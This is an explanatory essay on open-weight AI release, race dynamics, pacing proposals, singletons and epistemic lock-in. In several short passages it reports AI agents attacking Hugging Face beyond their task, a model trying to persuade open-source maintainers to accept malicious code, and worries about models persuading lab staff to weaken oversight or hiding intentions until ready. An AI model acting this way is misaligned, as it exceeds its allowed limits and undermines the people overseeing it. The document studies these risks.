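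Much less is known about biology, where the worst outcome is far worse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Those test results are only weak evidence that the models can give such help, and making a working weapon takes much more than a good written answer. AISI's figure of four to seven months applies only to cyber tasks, so it can't be used to predict how soon open models would offer the same help in biology.

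### Brooks's case against precaution

In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), guest commentator Brooks argues that evidence of this kind is too uncertain to justify keeping the best models closed. He says policymakers should consider how confident they are in a risk estimate, as well as the probability and size of the harm. He thinks restricting a general-purpose technology should require specific and compelling evidence, as restricting electricity or the web would.

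He adds that a model's safeguards are only one layer of protection. Banks can block suspicious payments, social media platforms can remove content, security firms can repair software, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests. Closed release also has a drawback that cautious people tend to leave out. If frontier models become essential, everyone will have to rent them from a few companies and trust systems they cannot inspect, which Brooks calls "digital feudalism".

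Part of the argument is now out of date. In August 2025 Brooks wrote that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. Both predate the jump that AISI measured in April 2026. Bengio and colleagues now find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers use AI in their operations, though they still can't say whether this has made attacks more numerous or more severe.

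Requiring strong evidence of danger before restricting release is also riskier when release cannot be undone, because the proof that published weights are dangerous may be an attack that uses them. Brooks concedes that open models may be impossible to withdraw, and he would accept a rule that developers get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and record their reasons for publishing. That is close to the testing Amodei wants. They disagree mainly about what to do when the results are worrying but uncertain. Brooks would normally allow release in those cases.

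### Whether smaller harms would come first

Scott Alexander expects open weights to cause serious harm but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once one begins, so acting early is worth the trouble only if the first warning would come too late. He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

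Alexander thinks misuse will give earlier warnings. He expects criminals to use open models to hack companies, causing billions of dollars in damage, and governments to step in long before the internet stops working. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects a government to ban everything as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax campaign kills two people.

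He also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI doubles its effect and the time AI multiplies it a thousandfold. The argument depends heavily on both rates. If attempts happen at random, r times a year on average, and that period lasts t years, the chance of at least one attempt during it is 1 − e^(−rt).

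| Average number of attempts | Chance of a warning in two years | Chance of a warning in six months |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 33% | 10% |
| One a year | 86% | 39% |
| Three a year | over 99% | 78% |

Alexander answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would move the world down the table. That is plausible, though nobody knows the rates. Alexander also says that hacking alone should get people's attention, but this assumes that a government alarmed by hacking would also restrict models that are dangerous in biology. It might just order companies to improve their security.

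Even a prompt ban would stop only later releases. For a ban to prevent a catastrophe, the warning has to come from a model too weak to cause one, and governments have to act before anyone publishes a stronger model. If the dangerous model is already on thousands of computers when the first attack happens, a ban would make it harder to find but would not remove the existing copies.

Alexander relies on a panicked government reaction for safety, but a government that "bans everything" could also harm knowledge by taking open models away from honest researchers along with criminals. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but wants to give their supporters the chance to prove him wrong. If he is right, people who expect open release to improve knowledge over fifty years may get only a few years of new open frontier models, plus whatever they can still do with the old copies.

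### Harm from closed developers' own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, one of the main institutions of open research. Closed weights didn't prevent the attack, which involved no misuse by outsiders.

During an evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to convince people working on an open-source project to accept malicious code. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, cite this as a sign that persuasion attacks are no longer theoretical. They are particularly concerned that a model could talk people inside a frontier laboratory into decisions that weaken its containment or oversight. That danger exists before a model's release and is the same whether the developer plans to publish the weights or sell access.

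These incidents weaken the case for concentrating the most capable models in a few companies, because that case assumes the companies can control them. They do less to support publishing the models. OpenAI could at least shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, which would have been impossible if copies had been available for download.

Closed weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could strip the safeguards from a model stronger than any open one and would have no reason to share it with researchers. The public would then bear much of the risk of open release without being able to study the model.

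## Races, pauses and a single authority

A developer that finds its own agents attacking other companies may want to stop training until it knows why. Whether it can stop without being overtaken depends partly on how closely its rivals follow, and open release tends to keep them close. In the long-term part of his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom considers AI systems at or far above human level, where one mistake might be permanent. All the other effects of release on knowledge depend on people surviving and remaining free to find their errors.

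### Bostrom's long-term argument

Bostrom judges openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that hold such systems to use them for the common good. A society could solve one without the other, since a dictator might have a perfectly obedient AI, or a well-meaning government might have one it could not control.

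Openness could affect both problems by speeding up AI development, by making the race between developers closer, or by letting more outsiders take part.

Whether faster development is good depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so people alive now could gain a great deal if AI cured diseases sooner. If future generations count equally, a few years' delay matters little compared with whether the arrival of advanced AI goes well. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research. Openness would speed up that research less than other AI research, because safety researchers already share most of their work. But an early superintelligence might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom gives these arguments about speed fairly little weight, because he expects a bit more openness to speed up development only modestly.

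Bostrom worries more about closer competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the front and the leader may be unable to pause. Some safety measures might be impossible to build until the rest of the system exists, and he imagines one that takes six months of extra work. A leader that did the work could lose its place to a less careful developer, and a large enough group of rivals will probably include one willing to go ahead without it. A leader may also be unable to accept a safe system that performs worse, such as one that runs a hundred times slower. With a big lead, it could use that system until it found a better one.

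Wider participation can also improve safety. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get much more feedback on capability. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they may care more about safety because they have less to gain from the product. Bostrom therefore favours openness about safety techniques almost without reservation, and generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance, all of which is possible without publishing code.

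He also considers sharing now and closing later, when the control problem becomes urgent. This would avoid much of the danger, but rivals would have little reason to trust a promise to share that the developer could withdraw just when it mattered.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how competition affects safety when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

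A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now has an extra ε chance of causing a disaster. The gain, εse/µ, equals the loss, ε/2, when s = µ/(2e). With µ = 2 and e = 1, both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

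If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the weaker team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake. Averaged over all possible leads, with µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when µ = 2:

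| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information usually raises the danger because teams that discover they are evenly matched cut their safety sharply. Teams that discover a huge lead can't offset this, since they can't be more than completely safe. But when capability and enmity are both low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own capability. More teams also usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Extra teams then reduce the risk because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut safety.

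The model has no variable for openness, but sharing algorithms would plausibly narrow differences in capability, lowering µ. With two fully informed teams and enmity (e) set at 1, halving µ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent. However, Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology as a way to build trust. If sharing halved enmity too, the risk would return to 42 per cent, because in this case it depends only on the ratio of µ to e. The model therefore supports Bostrom's worry only if openness reduces µ by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity.

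The model makes the race look dangerous by assuming that the first AI determines the entire outcome, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that precautions always slow development. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster harms all teams equally. So far, releasing the best AI model has given a company a lead of months, and customers often prefer a more reliable product. Both facts weaken the incentive to cut safety. They might stop being true if one company's AI began to improve itself much faster than its rivals could follow.

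### When rivals would slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that developers choose only once. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

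The result depends on the effective hazard rate, a summary measure of how dangerous a race would be. If this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, the firms may race or keep a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

One of their examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard rate is 0.9. If the firms start level, a safe pace is worth 0.4 to each and a race is worth about 0.345, so both would prefer the safe pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing.

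Even when the firms reach a safe pace, the one behind slows down only once it has caught up. A leader that wants to stop the race therefore has to give up its lead and trust its rival not to overtake it.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy can make a safe pace harder to maintain. If a firm can hide a new capability until it deploys it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more from cheating. At intermediate levels of danger, a safe pace lasts only if the rival can react soon enough. This is compatible with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because firms use the information differently in the two settings. In a single race, a team uses it to decide how much risk to take, while in a continuing race, a firm uses it to check whether its rival has kept to the pace. Developers in 2026 make new decisions every month, so the continuing race describes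 their situation better. However, that model assumes that there are only two firms and that both know exactly when capability has outrun safety, which nobody knows today.

Published weights would supply only part of the information needed, because they don't cover any stronger model the developer is still training. An inspector inside the company could report on that model without anyone publishing its weights.

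Other models lead to different conclusions about whether fear of disaster restrains anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because each player would suffer the same harm whoever deploys first, so the prospect of disaster doesn't affect the decision to wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium. It assumes that a country which races and wins still has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Fear can restrain a developer if its own restraint makes disaster less likely. One firm's restraint may reduce the risk a lot when there are only two firms, but hardly at all when dozens of groups have similar AI models. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence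 (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Most of them were probably far from the frontier, but open weights bring such groups closer to it.

### The calls of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He had long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, but he now thinks more is needed. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI systems have begun to help build their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how far agents can go beyond their task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks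 "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

Embedded evaluators would be the first of Amodei's three steps. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime, so he wants better protection against theft of model weights, as well as the limits on chips and distillation he already supported.

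In the 2013 model, those measures against China would widen the leader's lead, which leaves more room for caution, but they would probably increase enmity, which makes caution less attractive. The measures could also leave researchers with weaker open-weight models, since Chinese companies publish many of the best ones.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh describe an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. They also mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of today's leading companies.

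The governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Each side took the other's ambitions as a reason to keep going, which sustains the racing equilibrium.

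Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he sets out principles for legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how companies build AI. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to set a good example, which encourages others to race as well, and that it could set the same example from second place. As evidence for the race to the top, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This may well work for practices that require little sacrifice, but a company that gives up six months of progress loses far more than a few job candidates.

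### How long a pause could last

The six-month pause Bostrom imagines is about as long as the capability lag, which is roughly four to seven months. This table shows where a closed leader would stand, in months of progress at the usual speed, if it paused for six months while the open-weight developers behind it continued.

| Lead before the pause | Followers keep their speed | Followers slow to half speed |
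|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| 6 months | Level | 3 months ahead |
| 7 months | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |

Followers might slow down even if they didn't want to, because some of their progress may come from distilling the leader's models and copying its methods. They would have less to copy if the leader released nothing new, and would then find it easier to catch up with the leader than to overtake it. But nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on the leader, and a company with good researchers and enough chips could keep making progress without it.

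The nearest rival may also be another closed company. Alberto considers Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of everyone else, so if either paused alone, the other could take the lead within weeks, even if open weights were banned. If both paused, how long they could do so before someone else reached the frontier would depend on the developers behind them, so open release matters more for a joint pause than for a lone one.

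A leading developer that published its own weights would have no lead in released models to use up during a pause, because any competitor could start from the same model the next day.

A successful slowdown could also prolong the danger from open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t...* argues that detailed forecasts such as AI 2027 ignore what people do with open models while the leading laboratories wait. Terrorists could use them to develop a virus before more advanced AI is available for defence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied that few groups want to build such viruses. He also expected open models to matter little by the time they became dangerous, because far more powerful systems would detect and stop the people misusing them. This second argument assumes that AI advances very fast, so a more effective slowdown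 would weaken it.

### Leaked algorithms and published weights

When Bostrom wrote his paper, many people feared that one published idea could let almost anyone build a dangerous AI. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) warned that if someone released all the code for an AGI, anybody with enough computing power could run it, and it would be hard to stop. Scott Alexander argues that the need for computing power has since weakened this fear, because someone who steals the algorithm behind a frontier model still needs a huge data centre to train one.

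This need also makes a slowdown easier to enforce. A commenter on the AI 2027 essay compares large training runs to uranium enrichment, since both require big, expensive facilities that governments can find if they care enough.

Published weights avoid much of this obstacle because the developer has already done the expensive training. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the result of a training run that most universities and criminal groups could never afford. The same commenter was alarmed that a fine-tune costing about $4,500 had made a small open model competitive with frontier models at high school mathematics. The example is weak evidence about general ability, because it dates from 2025 and the model performed very poorly at everything else. Still, it shows why inspecting data centres could prevent new frontier training without preventing cheap improvements to models that people already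 have. Computing power would still limit how many copies of a very large model a small group could run.

### Fewer monopolies and fewer singletons

Closer competition also makes it less likely that one developer will become powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. OpenAI's founders gave this as a reason for starting the company, and Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

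Bostrom separates this from another effect, which is that openness makes a singleton less likely. A singleton is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level, which lets the world make and keep common decisions. It need not be a monopoly, in which only a few people decide. If every country had a vote in a body that could enforce limits on AI, the world would have a singleton in which many people shared power. A few people could also decide the future without a singleton, as would happen if five dictators each controlled an advanced AI and could agree on nothing. Someone can therefore oppose monopolies and still want a singleton.

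Bostrom wants a single authority mainly because some future weapon may be cheap to make and nearly impossible to defend against. In a world with several independent powers, somebody would eventually use it, deliberately or by accident. He also fears that competing owners would create digital workers until each one earned only its running costs, and that no government could protect those workers' welfare because the business would move elsewhere.

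Openness might not prevent small groups from winning. Suppose a powerful AI requires three new ideas, and a researcher has about a 1 per cent chance of finding each one in a year. A secretive team of 100 has about a 63 per cent chance of finding any given idea within a year and a 25 per cent chance of finding all three. A lone researcher has about one chance in a million of finding all three. If others publish two of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises to 1 per cent and the team's to 63 per cent. The team is still far ahead, but a lone researcher could now plausibly win, particularly if there are thousands like her. This example follows a simple model of Bostrom's, which he calls unrealistic, and it leaves out computing power. If computing power is scarce, openness about algorithms gives more influence to governments and rich companies.

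Bostrom argues that many AIs could keep each other in check, as some people hope, without protecting humans, especially if the AIs shared a design flaw. He points out that competition among modern humans did not help the other human species they once lived alongside. He thinks closer competition makes the political problem worse for anyone who mainly wants to avoid human extinction or permanent ruin. He finds it more plausible that closer competition is desirable for people who mainly care about those alive today, because it would spread the benefits more widely.

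### A single Western project

Some proposals would merge Western AGI efforts into a single project closely tied to the US government. Tom and Rose, writing for the research organisation Forethought, find it very unclear whether this would help, and guess that it would do more harm than good.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but regulation might also slow that race. Competition also has benefits, since companies examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooled computing power could give the US a longer lead and more time to pause later, but China might merge its own projects in response or try harder to steal the model. If politicians had justified the merged project as the way to beat China, it would also be hard to stop when stopping was most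 important.

A single project could also make security better or worse. It would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would attract more serious attacks.

Tom and Rose are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's malpractice, and a single project would have no such rivals in the West. Its staff could more easily build an AI secretly loyal to a few people. Competing companies sell their models because they would lose business if they didn't, but a single project would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. Legislators could require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but it might ignore the requirement once it was powerful enough.

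They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who put it much higher could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a merger. Even then, a single Western project would not be a singleton, because the race with China would continue. The project could concentrate power at home without achieving the global coordination for which Bostrom wants a single authority.

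### One authority or several

In a race, companies and governments decide within months what AI systems should value and how much control to give them. A true singleton, a single authority with the power to stop every developer, could give people decades to debate these questions before anyone did something irreversible, and no country would lose its position by waiting. It might also reduce the secrecy that harms inquiry now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing hinders public debate about the risks by promoting secrecy, and makes it harder for the US and China to cooperate on safety research.

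In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann argues that people have examined the dangers of a single authority much less than those of a multipolar world. Such an authority could impose values that much of humanity rejects. It might stagnate, as Duettmann thinks research ethics boards have, and the struggle to control it would favour ruthless people. Fewer independent groups would test its AI systems for deception. Rival powers might attack first if they saw it coming. Duettmann concedes that a multipolar world would face the spread of dangerous weapons, repeated attempts at takeover and failures to cooperate, and claims only that it might be the lesser evil.

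Duettmann hopes technology can reduce those failures. Personal AI assistants could search for agreements that benefit everyone and negotiate the terms. Programs that could read each other's code might cooperate because each could check what the other would do. Researchers can't yet reliably predict a language model's behaviour from its weights, so although open weights seem to make such checks easier, a country could not yet safely base a treaty on reading its rival's model.

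Having more independent powers raises both the chance of disaster and the chance of correction. Suppose each power has a 1 per cent chance every year of releasing something catastrophic. Over fifty years, the chance of such a release is 39 per cent with a single power and over 99 per cent with ten independent powers. If each power also has a 1 per cent chance every year of discovering that a belief everyone relies on is badly wrong, ten powers would almost certainly find the error in that time, while one probably would not. But a single release can cause a catastrophe, whereas a discovery helps only if other people hear of it and accept it.

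An authority could also be wrong about which research is dangerous. If it banned a safe kind of research, nobody could lawfully run the experiment that would show its mistake. In a multipolar world, another country might run that experiment, and everyone would learn the result, good or bad.

An international body could stop a race without controlling everything people learn from AI. It could limit only the largest training runs and leave smaller models, published research and public criticism alone. People could use the time gained to study open-weight models below the limit and to argue that it was set in the wrong place. But the body would need the power to inspect data centres everywhere, and its officials might gradually extend that power to smaller models or to research they disliked. If the limits expired every few years unless member states renewed them, the body would regularly have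 to defend the evidence for them, but each renewal would also give a member that expected to win the race a chance to leave.

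## How early choices could fix later beliefs

Limits on AI that expire unless governments renew them protect people only while those governments can judge the evidence. That ability may improve or decay over decades, partly because of the AI models people already rely on. Many people who care about the far future therefore worry about which of these happens first. An early mistake does little lasting harm if each generation corrects part of it, but it can persist if it damages the means of correcting it.

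Suppose a society has two AI assistants, one reliable and one not, and 60 per cent of people use the reliable one. Each member of the next generation asks three random people from the previous generation and adopts the assistant most of them use. After five generations, 97 per cent use the reliable assistant. If only 40 per cent had used it at the start, the figure would be 3 per cent. Real people do more than copy each other, but the example shows how a modest difference at the start can decide the outcome.

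### Why good and bad reasoning reinforce themselves

The better people's information and reasoning tools are, the more easily they can recognise what would improve their reasoning further. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) argues that the direction a society takes early in the development of AI could therefore have large compounding effects. It gives the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of improvement, and cults and Scientology as examples of decay. Cults often move members into shared housing and cut them off from relatives who ask questions, and Scientology treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

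AI adds two feedback loops. An inaccurate model makes its successors more likely to be inaccurate, because they are trained partly on its output. Users also learn from early models what to expect from an assistant, which affects what companies can sell later. People used to flattery, for example, may not pay for an assistant that disagrees with them.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) gives another reason why timing matters. People may welcome a new way of finding the truth while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, but oppose it once they know it won't.

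Forethought accepts that these loops meet resistance. Distorting what people believe takes willing helpers, and blatant distortion provokes opposition. Good habits need upkeep, which people neglect when things are going well. Institutions also adapt, liars get subtler as audiences get wiser, and audiences that lose trust look for new ways to check what they are told. But Forethought expects AI to weaken this resistance, because automated labour can replace the helpers and AI may change what people see and hear faster than institutions can respond.

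The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Forethought chose them knowing how they turned out. Plenty of cults have collapsed, and plenty of censors have lost control of what people believed. Beliefs can clearly reinforce themselves, but nobody knows how often bad early beliefs last.

In the bad future Forethought describes, powerful companies and states mislead the public and then become confused themselves, because their AI systems train on the same misleading text. A footnote describes an alternative in which an elite keeps accurate beliefs and leaves everyone else misled indefinitely. Closed release makes this alternative easier, because a developer can keep its best model for its own staff and sell the public a different one. If open-weight models stay within a few months of the frontier, outsiders can compare the public version with a model nearly as good as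 the developer's best. Even then, the elite might have more computing power, better private data and the money to act first on what it learns.

### When everyone learns from one source

Suppose nearly everyone asks the same hosted assistant about economic policy, and it overstates the benefits of a policy that suits its developer. Journalists and students repeat the claim. The developer then trains its next model on their articles and conversations, in which thousands of people seem to support the claim independently. This can happen without anyone planning it. Forethought points out that a company could use something like its own profits as a training signal without noticing the bias this causes.

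*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models such a loop mathematically. An AI adviser and n users try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each repeatedly takes noisy measurements of it. The users report their beliefs and their confidence to the AI. The AI combines these reports and announces the result, which each user combines with her own measurements. She treats the AI as an independent source, although its view already includes hers, so she counts the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to the other users.

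Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Each time a belief travels from the users to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

nλ₁λ₂

If this product is below 1, the echoes fade, old and new evidence end up counting about equally, and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, each echo is stronger than the last. At 1.1, evidence from the start eventually counts about 117 times as much as evidence that arrives fifty round trips later. The group grows increasingly confident in whatever its first measurements happened to suggest, and new measurements have little effect on its beliefs.

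When trust is equal in both directions, the group locks in once that trust exceeds 1/√n:

| Users sharing one AI | Trust above which they lock in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

These thresholds assume that trust stays the same as the group grows, so they may overstate the risk from large shared services. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. An AI that averaged its users' views, instead of adding up their confidence, would give each user a weight of about 1/n. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than their own evidence, which they may well do on subjects they know little about.

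Qiu and colleagues also argue that giving every user a personalised AI would only shrink the echo chamber to one person. Under their formula, an echo chamber of one requires far more trust than an echo chamber of thousands, but someone who chose her assistant because it agrees with her may have that much trust.

Researchers simulated a feedback loop with a hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, another copy, presented as an expert, summed up the group's opinions, and the group's members then updated their own. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, so the loop could produce agreement without new facts. The simulation is weak evidence about people, because every participant was the same model and the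 researchers told the copies how much to trust the expert.

Evidence from real users is mixed. The WildChat collection contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in these users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 ones. They also examined three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The trend in variety turned downwards each time on their main measure, but results on their other measures differed for one of the switches. Among the heaviest 1 per cent of users, results on all six measures indicated a fall after updates, and two of the six results were statistically significant.

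Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Their method assumes that other influences change smoothly around the switch dates. Even if they do, a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from newer human text, and any of these differences could change what people ask about. A drop in the variety of conversations also doesn't show that people came to hold false beliefs.

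They want randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run. Outsiders could also run some, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. With an open-weight model, outsiders could train successive versions with and without users' messages, which would test the loop much more directly.

### When each community has its own AI

Having several AIs would stop one developer's error from reaching everybody, but people can also get stuck in separate camps. Gooen (2025) imagines this happening from 2028 in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labels speculative fiction. Trump's supporters use one reasoning AI, the far left another, and people in the middle a third. The most accurate AI is slow, expensive, unpleasant to talk to and unpopular for its controversial views. Evaluations show it is the best, but few people care, and a rival AI has become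 very good at making its users distrust the accurate one.

People then give their AIs money to bet against each other, which ought to expose the inaccurate ones. The accurate AI wins at first. Soon all the AIs agree about precise, near-term facts, and the losers develop worldviews in which the bets don't matter, or which nobody can test. People make good short-term decisions while their deeper beliefs diverge. The AIs then compete for undecided people, who are easier to win over than committed ones. Eventually most people with money or influence belong to a camp and leave more and more decisions to its AI.

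Gooen has no data and leaves open how much of an advantage honest AIs would have. But the story shows a weakness in the case for variety. Disagreement exposes an error only if somebody treats it as a reason to check, as the pharmacist does when looking up a dose after seeing two different ones. A person whose assistant blames every disagreement on the other side's bias doesn't check.

Open weights make such assistants cheaper to build, because any movement can fine-tune a published model. But closed release doesn't prevent them. A company that sells to everyone has a commercial reason to tell each customer what she likes to hear, so one developer could supply assistants to all the camps.

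### Why the effects might not fade

Most people's influence on history fades as they die, their successors disagree with them, and wars and inventions upset what they built. A common objection to planning for the far future is that the effects of today's choices will fade in the same way. The philosopher William MacAskill replies, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that constant change so far doesn't guarantee constant change later. History could settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot.

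MacAskill looks for "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, would last for a meaningful share of civilisation's existence, and should change people's expectations of how good the far future will be. He finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests that change is impossible, but a ruler who could change his mind and never does would have much the same effect.

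Advanced AI could remove several of the things that have kept societies changing. A dominant government could have an AI enforce its constitution, store copies of its weights in many places, and consult an original copy to check that the working versions hadn't drifted. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that such institutions could pursue a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years. The same unchanging copies that let researchers repeat old tests could help a regime preserve an old doctrine. Rulers might also live indefinitely or design successors who share their views, in which case younger generations would no longer abandon their elders' mistakes.

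Temporary control could grow into permanent control. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and then another forty. This works only if its hold on power strengthens fast enough. A government with a 10 per cent chance of losing power each term has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every term, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

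Beliefs could become fixed even without a single ruler. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several powers could keep their positions indefinitely. MacAskill still thinks dictatorship makes good reflection less likely, because a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. His personal judgement is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Much of his case depends on AI reaching human level within decades and then causing explosive technological progress.

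### Taking time before deciding

If early choices can last that long, people have good reason to postpone the irreversible ones. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection". Once humanity was reasonably safe from extinction and similar disasters, it would work out what is valuable before committing the universe's resources to anything. *Long reflection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists suggested lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's perhaps a million years. A research agenda reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might justify waiting.

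In the version of the long reflection quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill wants existential risks reduced to "basically zero" before it begins. That is a demanding condition, since Ord put the chance of extinction this century at one in six.

MacAskill doesn't want society to choose its utopia now. Wiblin, who interviewed him in February 2026, summarises his reason as the risk of locking in errors that nobody can yet see. A reviewer in Prospect agrees with MacAskill's emphasis on moral exploration and argues for encouraging reason, reflection and empathy over any fixed set of moral answers.

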